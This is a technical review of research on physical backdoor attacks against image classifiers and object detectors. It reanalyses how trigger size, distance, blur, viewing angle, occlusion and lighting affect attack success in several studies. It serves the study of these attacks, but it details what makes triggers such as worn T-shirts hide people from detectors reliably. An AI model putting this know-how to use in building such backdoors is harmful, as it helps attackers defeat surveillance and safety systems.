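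The full *DETOUR* method varies the trigger's size during training. With the trigger in the corner, its attack success rate, averaged over six attack goals, was 94.16% at 50 pixels and 94.08% at 70. The average for a backdoor in the style of Gu and colleagues fell from 94.37% to 90.25%. Most of that drop came from two goals, labelling everything as a person (85.23% to 76.60%) and making objects disappear (96.66% to 87.47%).

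The researchers present this as evidence that their backdoor works across varying distances. However, a 70-pixel trigger corresponds to an object closer to the camera than a 50-pixel one, and they give no such comparison for triggers smaller than 50 pixels, where the fixed-size backdoor had failed almost completely.

### A trigger that scales with the person

As a person moves away from the camera, a print on their T-shirt shrinks in the image by the same proportion as they do. The focal length $f$ and distance $Z$ cancel in the ratio of their apparent widths, leaving only the ratio of their real widths. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (Qian, Ji and colleagues, 2023) uses this relationship to prepare a backdoor for changes in distance.

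Qian and colleagues wanted the detector YOLOv5 to stop reporting any person who wore the trigger, a picture of a face. Their training images came from COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs in which people appear at many sizes. An earlier method had stamped a trigger of constant size on every person, but they scaled the trigger to the box around each person, so the training images covered a realistic range of distances.

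At a poisoning rate of 10%, the variable-size trigger had an ASR of 85.86%, while fixed-size triggers ranged from 50.42% (20 pixels wide) down to 31.15% (120 pixels wide). Varying the size had little effect on detection in ordinary pictures. Average precision, a standard score for detectors, was 74.1% for people without the trigger, compared with 74.1% to 75.4% for the fixed-size versions.

Qian and colleagues do not state how large the triggers in the test images were. If those triggers also scaled with the person, the variable-size backdoor was tested on sizes used in its training, while the fixed-size ones mostly were not. That would be a reasonable test of distance, but the 50.42% would not measure how well a 20-pixel backdoor responds to a 20-pixel trigger.

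Their measurements at known distances come from a virtual world. They dressed 3D human models in T-shirts with the trigger and rendered them at 2, 7 and 12 m. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the detector missed the person.

| Detector | 2 m | 7 m | 12 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 0.00 | 0.00 | 8.33 |
| Baseline backdoor | 91.66 | 16.66 | 12.50 |
| Full method of Qian and colleagues | 100.00 | 83.33 | 79.16 |

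Every percentage here is a multiple of 1/24, so each probably comes from only 24 images. If so, the difference between 83.33% and 79.16% is a single image. At 12 m, the baseline backdoor had effectively stopped working, since it hid three people out of 24 and a detector with no backdoor missed two.

The gap between the two backdoors at 7 m is too large to be chance in a small sample, but its cause is uncertain. The full method combined the variable-size trigger with adversarial training, which exposes the detector to deliberately difficult distortions. Qian and colleagues label the other backdoor only as the baseline, which could mean either an earlier backdoor with a fixed-size trigger or their own before adversarial training. The gain at long range could come from both changes if the baseline was the earlier backdoor, or from adversarial training alone if it was their own.

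Qian and colleagues also printed the trigger on a real T-shirt and used a smartphone to film people wearing it in a corridor and on a rooftop. Across nine videos, the full method hid the wearer in 35.94% to 78.10% of cases, compared with 3.47% to 21.84% for the baseline. The detector without a backdoor missed the wearer in at most 5.02% of cases. They report that shorter distances gave higher success rates, but they give no distances in metres for these videos, and their tests at measured distances did not use the real T-shirt.

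Qian and colleagues name fixed trigger size as the main reason that backdoors fail in the real world. Trigger size had a large effect in the stamped tests, but the videos do not show whether it is the main reason, because fabric folds, viewing angle and light varied along with distance.

### Long range in real video

Ma, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Dangerous Cloak*, reported much higher success with a T-shirt bought online for about $3.50. The trigger was the shirt's blue colour combined with a cartoon bear on the front, and it again made the detector miss the wearer. They tested it on 19 videos (about 11,800 frames in total) covering distance, angle, movement, lighting and creases. The ASR was 100% or close to it in most of the videos.

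They found that distance and lighting mattered most among these factors, because both affect how well the camera captures the logo. The effect of distance is consistent with the pixel counts for whole-frame detectors, where a distant logo can shrink to a few pixels while the person is still easy to detect.

Ma and colleagues may have got better results than Qian and colleagues for two reasons. They trained on frames from videos of volunteers wearing the actual shirt, so the poisoned images already included the camera's effects. Their trigger was also much larger because it included the colour of the whole shirt. The other shirts in the poisoned images had the same bear but were black or yellow, so colour alone was enough to distinguish the trigger in those images. A detector that relied partly on colour could still respond at distances where the bear was no longer recognisable.

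*CIS-BA* covers a still longer range. Its trigger is a person holding an umbrella overhead, which makes the backdoored detector mislabel or miss that person. The researchers trained the detectors on ordinary COCO photographs that happened to contain this arrangement, then filmed new scenes with an iPhone 13 at 60 frames a second. In a 780-frame indoor video at distances from 1 to 17 m, the ASR was between 96.37% and 99.52%, depending on the detector and the attack's goal.

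These rates are averages over the whole video and could hide a failure at the far end, though probably only a small one. The lowest rate corresponds to about 28 failed frames. If the person covered the 16 m once at a steady pace and every failure happened at the greatest distances, the backdoor still worked up to a distance of more than 16 m.

The range is less impressive when the trigger is measured in pixels. With the camera in the worked example, an umbrella 1 m across at 17 m is about 27 pixels wide in a 640-pixel input, the same apparent size as the 6 cm sticker at 1 m. The arrangement also has no fine detail to lose, because the detector only has to recognise two large objects and their relative positions. A result like this cannot be applied to a sticker or a logo at the same distance.

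The detector in *CIS-BA*, YOLOv3, makes predictions on several grids, with finer grids for smaller objects. The researchers found the backdoor in the outputs of the 40×40 grid but not in those of the finer 80×80 grid. They attribute this to each cell of the finer grid covering too small an area to include both the person and the umbrella. If YOLOv3 relies on the finer grid for very distant people, the backdoor might weaken at that range, but the videos stop at 17 m.

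### Motion blur

A trigger that moves while the shutter is open leaves a streak. For sideways movement at speed $v$ and an exposure time $t$, the length of the streak in pixels is

$$b = \frac{v\,t\,f}{Z}.$$

Motion blurs the image of someone walking across the view at 1.4 m/s, 5 m from the same phone camera. With a shutter time of 1/500 of a second, typical of bright daylight, the blur is about 1.6 pixels long. At 1/30 of a second, which a phone might use indoors, it is about 27 pixels long, and the 6 cm sticker is only 35 pixels wide.

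Dividing the streak by the trigger's width gives

$$\frac{b}{w} = \frac{v\,t}{W},$$

from which distance and focal length have disappeared. In 1/30 of a second, the walker moves 4.7 cm. This is 78% of the sticker's width at any distance and with any lens, but less than 5% of the width of a 1 m umbrella. Standing further back makes the streak shorter in pixels without making the trigger any more legible. A larger trigger, slower movement or a shorter exposure does help.

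No published test appears to have measured ASR against real motion blur of a known length. Several studies filmed people who were moving, so their frames must contain some blur, but they did not report the amount of blur or its separate effect on ASR. Ma and colleagues list movement among their test conditions. Wenger and colleagues used an iPhone 11 to film volunteers wearing the bandana trigger in places they had not used for training, and measured an ASR of 95% on faces extracted from the video.

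The *CIS-BA* videos probably contained little motion blur. They were shot at 60 frames a second, which limits each exposure to 1/60 of a second. In the 17 m video, the person faced the camera throughout while the distance changed, which suggests movement along the line of sight, and such movement hardly blurs the picture. At a distance of 5 m, a point half a metre from the centre of the view moves only a tenth as far across the image as it would if the person walked sideways at the same speed.

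Simulated blur is easier to control. Qian and colleagues applied increasing amounts of it to pictures with stamped triggers. Before adversarial training, their variable-size backdoor gave these results:

| Blur setting | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR (%) | 78.55 | 78.32 | 76.28 | 21.19 | 10.38 |

Blur hardly weakened the backdoor up to a setting of 20, but removed most of its effect by 50. Adversarial training raised the ASR at 50 to 34.06% but did not prevent the drop. Because the attack succeeds when a person goes undetected, blur alone could in principle inflate the ASR by hiding people. The ASR of 10.38% at the strongest setting suggests that this effect was small.

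Qian and colleagues do not relate these settings to a speed or a shutter time. In common image-editing code, the setting is the streak's length in pixels. If the same is true here, a 20-pixel streak in a 640-pixel picture corresponds to about 126 pixels in the original 4,032-pixel photograph. With a shutter time of 1/30 second, someone walking sideways would have to be about 1 m from the camera to produce that streak. Under that assumption, ordinary walking would rarely defeat this backdoor, although blur could still weaken small triggers on distant people. Blur from a moving person also differs from blur applied to a whole picture, because the background stays sharp unless the camera moves.

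### Blur, compression and noise on worn objects

Wenger and colleagues simulated poor image quality by adding blur, compression artifacts and noise to their test photographs. The settings below come from the 2021 conference version of their paper, *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, though the preprint also covers all three effects.

| Degradation | Range of settings | What it represents |
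|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | Kernel size from 1 to 40 | Poor focus, or movement of the person or camera |
| JPEG compression | 1 (minimum) to 39 (heavy) | Limited storage or bandwidth |
| Gaussian noise | Standard deviation from 1 to 60 | Noise in the camera |

The tested blur range includes realistic conditions. In the 24 cm face crop from the earlier example, a person walking sideways during a 1/30-second exposure leaves a streak about 44 pixels long. Gaussian blur with a 40-pixel kernel spreads detail over a similar width, but in every direction and with most weight at the centre. The loss of detail from distance is milder. At 20 m, each camera pixel covers about 6.5 pixels of the resized crop, which is near the low end of the tested range.

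JPEG compression may have been harsher in the experiment than in normal use. The photographs in the data set are 224 pixels wide, so each of JPEG's 8×8-pixel blocks spans 1/28 of the width. A phone compresses the much larger original, so each block covers less of the face, and shrinking the photograph afterwards averages out part of the compression error.

The effects on the six triggers were as follows:

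| Trigger | Result in the conference version |
|---|---|
| Bandana | ASR stays high, even where clean accuracy visibly falls |
| Sunglasses | ASR stays high, even where clean accuracy visibly falls |
| Dot stickers, white tape, outline tattoo, filled-in tattoo | ASR stays high for some and falls along with clean accuracy for others |

The supplement to the conference paper plots a curve for each trigger and each type of degradation. According to its text, the attack success rate stayed high for "most" of the six triggers, which implies at least two of the four smaller ones. The text does not name those triggers or give figures for individual curves.

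The advantage of the two largest objects makes sense because blur averages each pixel with its neighbours. A dark band across the eyes or a cloth over much of the face remains visible after blurring, while a small dot blends into the surrounding skin. Size mattered less in sharp photographs. The tattoos were similar in size to the earrings, but their ASR on the VGG16 network was 99%, compared with 69% for the earrings. Wenger and colleagues traced that difference to the earrings' position at the edge of the face.

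Qian and colleagues also tested random noise on their detector. Before adversarial training, the attack success rate was 83.07% without noise, 78.88% at a noise variance of 0.2 and 48.07% at 0.4. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual for such settings, even a variance of 0.2 is severe, because the standard deviation is almost half the full brightness range. The strongest noise that Wenger and colleagues used has a standard deviation of about a quarter of the range on the same scale. Both studies therefore suggest that ordinary camera noise matters less for a large trigger than how big the trigger appears in the image.

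### Why the two versions reach different conclusions

Wenger and colleagues changed their conclusion about poor-quality images between the preprint and the conference version of their paper. They first concluded that most triggers other than the bandana would probably fail in such images, but later concluded that physical backdoors "remain highly effective" despite blur, compression and noise.

The choice of triggers shown explains part of the difference. The conference version's main text shows curves only for sunglasses and the bandana, the two largest objects, and leaves the rest to the supplement. The preprint's conclusion also covers the smaller triggers, for which the conference version reports some decline too.

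The two versions also differ in how they assess a decline. The conference paper describes the backdoor as "degrading gracefully" where the ASR fell along with clean accuracy. If blur halved both figures, the backdoor would have held up well relative to clean accuracy, but it would work only half as often for an attacker who needs it at a particular door. The comparison with clean accuracy is still useful, because an operator would probably not rely on images in which the system fails to recognise anyone.

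The two versions may differ in more than emphasis. The preprint reports the bandana as the only exception, while the conference version reports the same good result for sunglasses. The researchers changed their training between versions, including lowering the poisoning rate from 30% to 25%. The new models may have handled degraded photographs better, but no test compares them with the old models on the same photographs.

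The preprint describes a JPEG scale on which 1 means heavy compression and 39 means the minimum, while the conference version describes the reverse. Anyone who compares the curves without noticing this will read one of them backwards. The reversal cannot explain the whole disagreement, because the conclusions also cover blur and noise.

Wenger and colleagues, like Li and colleagues in their noise test, do not report how often the backdoored models gave the target class for equally degraded photographs without a trigger. When the models with Wenger and colleagues' earring backdoors misclassified clean photographs, they tended to assign them to the target class. If blur strengthens a similar bias in the other models, that bias may account for some of the high success rates in poor images.

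## Viewing angle, pose and occlusion

The pixel counts for distance and resolution apply to a trigger that faces the camera. In practice, people turn their heads, mugs stand at odd angles and shirts crease, so a camera often captures a trigger from the side or captures only part of it. This changes the trigger's apparent shape as well as how much detail the image shows. Published success rates at wide angles range from below 5% to 100%, and much of that spread comes from differences in training data and in which frames the studies counted.

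### Rotating a trigger and turning it away

A picture that hangs crooked on a wall has rotated within the image plane. Its image keeps its size and proportions, and only its orientation changes. A picture fixed to a door turns away from the camera as the door opens, and its image gets narrower. For a small flat trigger that is not too close to the camera, the two changes move a point $(x, y)$ on the trigger as follows:

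$$\text{rotating by } \alpha:\; (x\cos\alpha - y\sin\alpha,\; x\sin\alpha + y\cos\alpha) \qquad\quad \text{turning by } \theta:\; (x\cos\theta,\; y)$$

Software can rotate a tilted image back with almost no loss. Face recognition programs often do this to level the eyes, which straightens a tilted head and any sticker on it. A trigger seen from the side looks narrower, and stretching it back to full width does not recover the lost detail, as with enlarging a distant trigger.

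This narrowing, called foreshortening, is slight at first. A flat trigger keeps 87% of its width at 30°, 50% at 60° and 26% at 75°. The 6 cm sticker from the earlier example, about 27 pixels wide at 1 m in a detector's 640-pixel input, shrinks to about 24, 14 and 7 pixels at those angles. At 1 m and 60°, its near edge looks only about 5% taller than its far edge.

Turning a solid object changes which of its surfaces are visible. A mug's handle may disappear behind it, and sunglasses seen from the side show one arm and the edge of a lens instead of two dark ovals. A model that has learned only the front of an object may fail to recognise it from the side, even if it still covers many pixels. A ball is an exception because its outline is a circle from every direction.

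Cloth bends around the body, so different parts of a print face different ways. For a rough estimate, suppose a print 30 cm wide lies on a chest shaped like a cylinder 100 cm around. When the wearer turns by 60°, about a fifth of the print is hidden, and the rest looks a little over half as wide as the whole print did from the front. Creases hide more of it and shift whenever the wearer moves, so two photographs from the same angle can differ.

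Pasquini and Böhme tested rotation within the image plane, including with a printed trigger. Eight volunteers held the printed trigger beside their faces in front of a webcam and matched it to a red frame on the screen. For comparison, the researchers stamped the trigger at the same position and angle onto a clean photograph of the same person. Success rates were similar, but the model was generally less confident with the printed trigger. For one volunteer, its confidence was lower even in the standard position, while for another the gap appeared only after moderate changes. The volunteers rotated, shifted and resized the trigger but kept it facing the camera, so printed and stamped triggers may not perform as similarly when the trigger turns away.

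### Turning a shirt by 30°

Qian and colleagues also turned their rendered figure away from the virtual camera to test the effect of turning alone. The table again gives the percentage of cases in which the detector missed the person.

| Detector | 0° | 30° | 60° |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Baseline backdoor | 91.66 | 20.83 | 4.16 |
| Full method of Qian and colleagues | 100.00 | 75.00 | 29.16 |

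Each percentage probably comes from 24 images, as in the distance test. If so, the baseline backdoor would have hidden the person in 22 images at 0°, 5 at 30° and 1 at 60°. Even with so few images, the drop between 0° and 30° is too large to be due to chance.

Lost pixel information, to which Qian and colleagues attribute the decline, cannot explain much of it. A flat print turned by 30° keeps 87% of its width. In their distance test, the print at 7 m covered about a twelfth of the pixels it had at 2 m, yet the full method still hid the person in 83.33% of cases. A print turned by 60° keeps half its pixels, but the full method succeeded in only 29.16% of cases. (The turning test was probably done at 2 m, since its results at 0° match those at 2 m exactly.) A more likely reason for the decline is that the training images showed the trigger at many sizes but always as a flat stamp, so the backdoor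 worked with a smaller trigger but not with one seen from the side.

Success was also higher at narrow angles than at wide ones in the paper's videos of a real T-shirt, but the paper does not report separate rates by angle.

### Success from five positions

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Detector Collapse*, studied a backdoor that disables a whole detector, either by flooding its output with false objects or by making it miss every real object. Their triggers were four fixed patterns, namely a chessboard, a Kitty picture, a basketball picture and a random pattern. By default, they stamped the trigger on training pictures at 50% opacity and an eighth of the picture's width and height.

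For the physical test, they varied the angle between camera and trigger from 15° to 165° and the distance from 1 to 5 m, recording 100 consecutive frames at each position. They report angle and distance as separate series of five positions each, so the results do not show how the two combine. They also tested a real basketball, using a detector trained on varied images of basketballs. The table gives the percentage of frames in which the attack worked. It omits the Kitty picture, whose results were close to the chessboard's.

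| What varied | Trigger | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle | Chessboard | 16.62 | 67.45 | 93.08 | 65.59 | 15.40 |
| Angle | Random pattern | 4.69 | 18.11 | 88.41 | 16.80 | 5.67 |
| Angle | Picture of a basketball | 15.01 | 54.83 | 94.95 | 60.27 | 14.29 |
| Angle | Real basketball | 58.45 | 84.96 | 91.53 | 86.32 | 60.03 |
| Distance | Chessboard | 54.09 | 82.79 | 31.72 | 4.86 | 0.00 |
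| Distance | Random pattern | 61.30 | 72.22 | 2.87 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Distance | Picture of a basketball | 53.88 | 90.10 | 39.60 | 4.57 | 0.00 |
| Distance | Real basketball | 53.69 | 96.01 | 98.01 | 86.67 | 40.50 |

Success in the angle series peaks in the middle, so 90° presumably means the trigger faced the camera. The ends of the range are then 75° from a frontal view, and at that angle a flat trigger appears about a quarter of its full width. At the intermediate angles, the chessboard and the basketball picture still worked in more than half of the frames, but the random pattern had already lost most of its effect. Narrowing an image merges neighbouring details, which may harm a random pattern more than a chessboard's large squares.

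In the distance series, the fixed patterns worked best at the second position and did not work at all at the fifth. The lower rates at the first position suggest that a trigger can be too close as well as too far. *DETOUR* found the same effect with a stamped trigger twice as wide as the one in training.

The real basketball was also about a third less successful as a trigger at the sides. A ball looks equally wide from every angle, so this drop must have come from some difference between the positions other than foreshortening, such as the background, the light, the visible seams or the ball's place in the picture. The same differences may have contributed to the drop for the flat patterns, so their figures probably overstate the effect of foreshortening alone.

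The figures are also less exact than they look. A share of 100 frames must be a whole percentage, so a value such as 16.62% must come from averaging that Zhang and colleagues do not explain. Consecutive frames are also nearly identical. Results differed even between frontal views, with the chessboard reaching 93.08% in the middle of the angle series but no more than 82.79% in the distance series, where it presumably faced the camera throughout.

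### Near-perfect rates with a shirt

Ma and colleagues report far higher success with their blue shirt and cartoon bear. Four of their videos include large turns. In the table, 0° means the wearer faces the camera, and the last three columns give the ASR in per cent for three detectors.

| Video | Angles | Distance | YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 | CenterNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seated wearer turns part of the way round | 0° to 150° | 1–2 m | 88.63 | 100 | 100 |
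| Wearer turns in a full circle | −180° to 180° | 1–2 m | 82.87 | 96.88 | 100 |
| Camera moves around a standing wearer | −180° to 30° | Up to 1 m | 100 | 99.76 | 100 |
| Wearer walks outdoors | −90° to 60° | Up to 7 m | 99.60 | 99.70 | 97.09 |

These rates must leave out frames in which the bear was hidden. The trigger is the blue shirt together with the bear, and Ma and colleagues note that the detectors found the wearer again once the bear was out of sight. Someone turning in a full circle at a steady pace has their back to the camera half the time, so an ASR based on all frames could not be much above 50%. The researchers do not explain how much of the bear had to be visible for a frame to count. The backdoor therefore worked in nearly all the frames they counted, which is a weaker result than success at every angle listed.

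In another video, people walked away from the camera and the detectors reported them as usual. Ma and colleagues marked the ASR as "N/A" because the bear was not visible. The shirt's blue cloth alone did not activate the backdoor from behind, although it may still help when part of the bear is in view.

The shirt also worked as a trigger when it creased. In a video of people standing up and sitting down again, the ASR was 100% for two of the detectors and 87.35% for YOLOv4.

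YOLOv3 had its lowest rates in the two indoor videos of a turning wearer, but angle may not be the main cause. The rates were even lower, at 67.17% and 75.08%, before Ma and colleagues added 50 training images. They chose those images for poor light and long distance, not for angle, so dim indoor light probably explains part of the shortfall. They are also inconsistent about which factors matter most, naming angle and lighting rather than distance and lighting when they discuss the crowded scenes.

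Angle may matter more once the backdoor has been weakened. Ma and colleagues retrained the CenterNet model to recognise two more kinds of object, which reduced its average ASR to 78.54%. The ASR was lowest, at 52.56%, in the outdoor video with large turns. It was 72.73% and 80.66% in two outdoor videos shot at the same range with the wearer facing the camera, and stayed at 100% in the three turning videos shot within 2 m. The wearer's distance and movement could also have differed between the outdoor videos, so this is only weak evidence that angle and distance compound each other's effects.

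### A trigger that looks the same from every side

*CIS-BA* reports similar success for its trigger, a person under an umbrella. In one indoor video of 1,140 frames, the person turned in a full circle 5.5 m from the camera. The ASR was at least 99.92% for YOLOv3 and between 95.70% and 96.46% for YOLOv8, depending on the attack's goal. In two other videos, with turns of up to 90° and distances of up to 11 m, the ASR was at least 99.57%.

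The researchers could include the back view because this trigger stays visible from behind. They define it by the positions of the boxes around the person and the umbrella. The top of the person's box must lie between the top and bottom of the umbrella's box, and the person's left and right edges must lie within the umbrella's width. An open umbrella looks much the same from every side, so a person who turns around beneath it hardly changes this arrangement. The result shows that the backdoor can work without a view of the person's face or front, but the test is much easier than turning a sticker by 60°.

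Tilting the umbrella or moving it to one side would be a harder test. In three more videos, the researchers changed the umbrella's position relative to the person, and the attack success rate ranged from 91.90% to 99.42%. The lowest rates came from a video with a different umbrella, where the attack failed when the positions of the umbrella and person were close to the limits of the trigger's definition.

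### Why the results disagree

Trigger size explains some of the gap. In three of the four turning videos by Ma and colleagues, the wearer was within 2 m of the camera. With the phone camera from the earlier examples and the 416-pixel input of their YOLO detectors, a 25 cm wide logo at 1.5 m would be about 50 pixels wide from the front and 13 at 75°. An umbrella is even larger. But Qian and colleagues also put their trigger on a shirt, apparently at 2 m, and their baseline backdoor mostly failed at 30°.

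Both teams wanted the detector to miss the wearer, so the attacker's goal does not explain that contrast either. The goal may matter for Zhang and colleagues, whose trigger has to disrupt detection across the whole picture. They also do not say how much disruption counts as a success, so their rates are hard to compare with the others.

The type of detector can matter more than the angle. When Ma and colleagues used their poisoned images to train Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions of the picture before classifying them, the average ASR was 14.26%. It was 0% even in an indoor video where the wearer faced the camera throughout. After they changed the training procedure as well as the data, the average rose to 94.00%, and the rates in the four turning videos ranged from 84.42% to 97.41%. A low rate in a turning video therefore doesn't by itself show that the angle was responsible.

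Ma and colleagues' definition of success favours their result. They leave out frames without a visible bear, and they count the person as hidden whenever the detector's box and the true box overlap by less than half (shared area divided by the total area the two boxes cover), so a badly placed box around the wearer counts as a success. They also report one rate for a whole video, which can hide failures at particular angles. Averaging cannot explain the whole difference, because the chessboard in *Detector Collapse* averages only 51.63% over the five angles.

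The range of views in the training images seems the best explanation for the rest. The fixed patterns in *Detector Collapse* and the face print used by Qian and colleagues were flat stamps. Ma and colleagues took about 500 training images from videos of three volunteers wearing the real shirt, which would include creases and probably some partly turned bodies. *CIS-BA* relabelled 1,779 ordinary photographs, which show people and umbrellas from many directions. The basketball results also fit. At the sides, the real ball worked in about 59% of frames with a detector trained on varied images, compared with about 15% for the flat picture. However, that comparison changed both the object and the training images.

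A cleaner test, which none of these studies ran, would train one backdoor on front views and another on many views, then film the same object from measured angles. *DETOUR* trains on many views of a real mug, but its tests use software to paste those views into pictures. The training loss may also matter, along with the choice of images. In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) add a penalty to the loss to make the backdoor less dependent on the trigger's position and size. They report that their method transfers better from synthetic to physical triggers than earlier methods, which they criticise for lacking physical validation.

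### Covering part of the trigger

A hand or a bag strap in front of a trigger hides part of it but doesn't change the shape of the rest. Pasquini and Böhme simulated this by deleting parts of the square trigger before stamping it, so the photograph underneath showed through. They tried five ways of choosing which pixels to delete and compared the attack success rate for each with the same share of the trigger missing.

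| Part of the trigger deleted | Effect on ASR in the face recogniser |
|---|---|
| Random pixels | Falls as more pixels are missing |
| Bottom-right part | About the same as for random pixels |
| Outer part | About the same as for random pixels |
| Top-left part | Falls much more than for random pixels |
| Inner part | Falls much more than for random pixels |

The share of the trigger that is covered poorly predicts whether this model's backdoor will activate. A thumb over the middle of the printed square might stop the backdoor from working, while the same thumb over the edge might have little effect.

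Pasquini and Böhme suggest that the top-left part may matter because of what it covers in the photograph. When they deleted trigger pixels that had covered part of a face, they removed evidence for the target identity and exposed evidence for the real person. A real obstacle would hide the trigger without uncovering the face, so it might do less damage in the same place. It would also add its own colours and edges, which could disrupt the model's prediction or have no effect.

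The difference in importance between parts of the trigger did not appear in the age-recognition model, where all five kinds of deletion had similar effects. That model often predicted the target class even without the trigger, so differences between the deletions would have been harder to see. Its trigger also had a different pattern, in which the useful detail may have been spread more evenly.

No published test appears to have measured ASR while a real object covered a known share of the trigger. Ma and colleagues show a picture in which something partly blocks the bear in dim light and the detector still misses the wearer, but they don't report a separate success rate for such cases.

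Simulated rain is the closest substitute for a direct test of occlusion. Qian and colleagues drew raindrops over pictures with stamped triggers. When they raised the number of drops from 50 to 250, the attack success rate fell only from 74.08% to 69.38% before adversarial training, and from 78.74% to 76.25% after it. They say this is because the drops were spread fairly evenly and did not completely hide the trigger's important features.

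In the rooftop videos of the real T-shirt, the full method hid the wearer in 61.42% to 78.10% of cases in the three videos shot in rain, and in 35.94% to 62.56% in the three shot in sunshine. Rain is unlikely to have helped by covering the trigger, so differences in light, distance or angle probably mattered more. A hand or another person covers one continuous area, which is more like deleting the middle or a corner of the trigger than scattering drops across it.

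## Lighting and printed colour

A trigger that faces the camera at a suitable distance may still reach the model in the wrong colours. Scene lighting and the camera's automatic settings both affect colour, and printers don't reproduce a trigger's colours exactly. Few backdoor studies separate these causes, so part of the evidence comes from studies of adversarial patches.

### How light becomes a pixel value

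The light a camera records from a surface depends on the light that falls on it and on how much of each wavelength it reflects. Let $E(\lambda)$ be the incoming light at wavelength $\lambda$, $R(\lambda)$ the share that the surface reflects, and $S_k(\lambda)$ the sensor's sensitivity in colour channel $k$ (red, green or blue). The camera scales the total by an exposure factor $e$, which combines shutter time, aperture and amplification, and by a white-balance gain $w_k$, which corrects for the colour of the light. A tone curve $g$ then turns the result into a pixel value $v_k$ between 0 and 255:

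$$u_k = w_k\, e \int E(\lambda)\,R(\lambda)\,S_k(\lambda)\,d\lambda, \qquad v_k = 255\; g\big(\min(u_k,\,1)\big)$$

Any surface bright enough to push $u_k$ above 1 comes out as 255, and differences in brightness above that point disappear.

In the common sRGB standard, $g(u) = 1.055\,u^{1/2.4} - 0.055$ for all but the darkest values. A grey surface recorded as 128 therefore has $u \approx 0.216$, about 22% of the maximum. Halving the light reduces $u$ to 0.108, which gives a pixel value of about 92, not 64. The table applies the same calculation to three surfaces with the exposure fixed.

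| Surface | Full light | Half the light | A quarter of the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| White paper | 255 | 188 | 137 |
| Mid-grey | 128 | 92 | 66 |
| Black ink | 30 | 19 | 11 |
| Difference between white and black | 225 | 169 | 126 |

The ratio of the light reflected by white paper to the light reflected by black ink is the same in every column. But the difference between their pixel values shrinks, so a black-and-white trigger loses contrast in the image the model receives.

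Automatic exposure may undo much of this. If the whole scene gets half the light, the camera can double $e$ and bring the grey back to about 128, though with more motion blur or noise. But when someone stands in front of a bright window, the camera may reduce the exposure to suit the window, which darkens a trigger on the person's face even though the light on the face is the same. Phones also use their own tone curves, which sometimes vary across a picture, so real values will differ from those in the table.

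### Shadow, glare and coloured light

Uniform dimming is the easiest lighting change to correct, because one exposure setting suits the whole picture. A shadow across half a trigger is harder to correct, because a longer exposure would brighten the shaded half but push the sunlit half past the maximum pixel value. If the shaded half gets a quarter of the light, its white areas have a pixel value of 137, close to that of mid-grey in full light. The shadow also adds an edge that the trigger did not have in training.

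Glare, unlike shadow, adds light. If a glossy sticker reflects a lamp towards the camera and adds a fifth of the light that white paper sends back, the pixel value of black ink rises from 30 to about 127. White stays at 255, so the contrast falls by more than 40%. Stronger glare turns the whole area white. The position of the glare depends on the angles between lamp, sticker and camera, so a small movement can hide a different part of the trigger.

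Coloured light affects the red, green and blue channels unequally, so a trigger's colours can shift by different amounts under the same lamp. Under a lamp that supplies half as much blue as daylight, white paper has red, green and blue values of about 255, 255 and 188 before white balance and looks yellowish. A deep yellow sticker changes much less because it reflects little blue.

White balance can correct the paper's colour by doubling the blue channel, but three channel gains cannot reverse every effect of a light source. Two materials with different reflectance curves $R(\lambda)$ can match in daylight and differ under an LED, which is called metamerism. A printed copy of a coloured object may therefore match the object in one room but not in another.

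### Nine brightness levels in Photoshop

In their preprint, Wenger and colleagues tested how lighting affects six triggers: the white sticker, the coloured dots, the bandana, the sunglasses and the two face tattoos. They left out the earrings, which had already performed poorly in good light. They divided Photoshop's lighting range into nine equal parts, from very dark to very bright, and adjusted the test photographs to the average of each part.

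The researchers found that lighting had minimal effect on either attack success rate (ASR) or clean accuracy for all six triggers, though they had thought that triggers much smaller than a face might be more sensitive to light. They present these results as curves and don't quote individual rates.

They say the likely explanation is that the pretrained face model behind their recognisers was already robust to lighting. As support, they report that the clean accuracy of a model without a backdoor followed the same trend. This shows that the pretrained features still identify faces at different brightness levels, but it is only indirect evidence that they still respond to a sticker. The argument is plausible because the researchers retrained only the last two layers, so the backdoor had to rely on largely the same features. Brightness augmentation during retraining cannot explain the result,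 since they flipped, rotated and shifted the training photographs but did not vary their brightness.

Editing a photograph in Photoshop leaves out much of what happens in poor light. The camera had already set the exposure and white balance and removed noise, so the darkened picture lacks the blur and noise of a real photograph taken in a dim room. The edit also changes the whole photograph at once, so it does not test a shadow on one cheek or a coloured lamp to one side. The nine levels do not correspond to measured amounts of light, so they cannot show how dark a room could be before a backdoor failed.

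This finding is compatible with the test by Li and colleagues in which darker trigger pixels lowered the ASR. They darkened only part of the trigger, which changed its contrast with its surroundings. Wenger and colleagues darkened the trigger and the face together, which largely preserves that contrast. Li and colleagues' backdoor also kept working when they varied the brightness of the whole picture. A shadow that falls only on the trigger is closer to their pixel test than to the Photoshop test. Trigger size and the networks may also matter, since Li and colleagues used a tiny patch and did not start from a face model trained on a large, varied collection.

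### Tests under real light

Studies with real cameras report a larger effect from lighting, though they rarely isolate it. Ma and colleagues listed it among the two factors that mattered most for their T-shirt trigger, but the videos they compared also differed in other ways. *CIS-BA* grades light, angle and distance by severity and combines them in its videos. The success rate was near 100% in the first four videos and about 5% lower in two with more extreme angles and longer distances. The combined changes had little effect on a trigger as large as a person under an umbrella, but the effect of light alone remains unknown.

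Wu, Liu and colleagues directly compared day and night in *FRBAT* (2026). Their trigger, a fluorescent mark on a traffic sign, is invisible until ultraviolet light makes it glow. They tested it at four distances and several angles.

| Distance | ASR by day | ASR at night |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 m | 90–100% | 90–100% |
| 3 m | No rate, pattern not clearly visible | 90–100% |
| 4 m | No rate, pattern not clearly visible | 50–100% |

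Every rate is a multiple of 10%, which suggests about ten trials for each combination of distance and angle, so 90% and 100% would differ by a single trial. The loss of the pattern at 3 m by day is much clearer evidence, and Wu and colleagues call ambient light the dominant factor.

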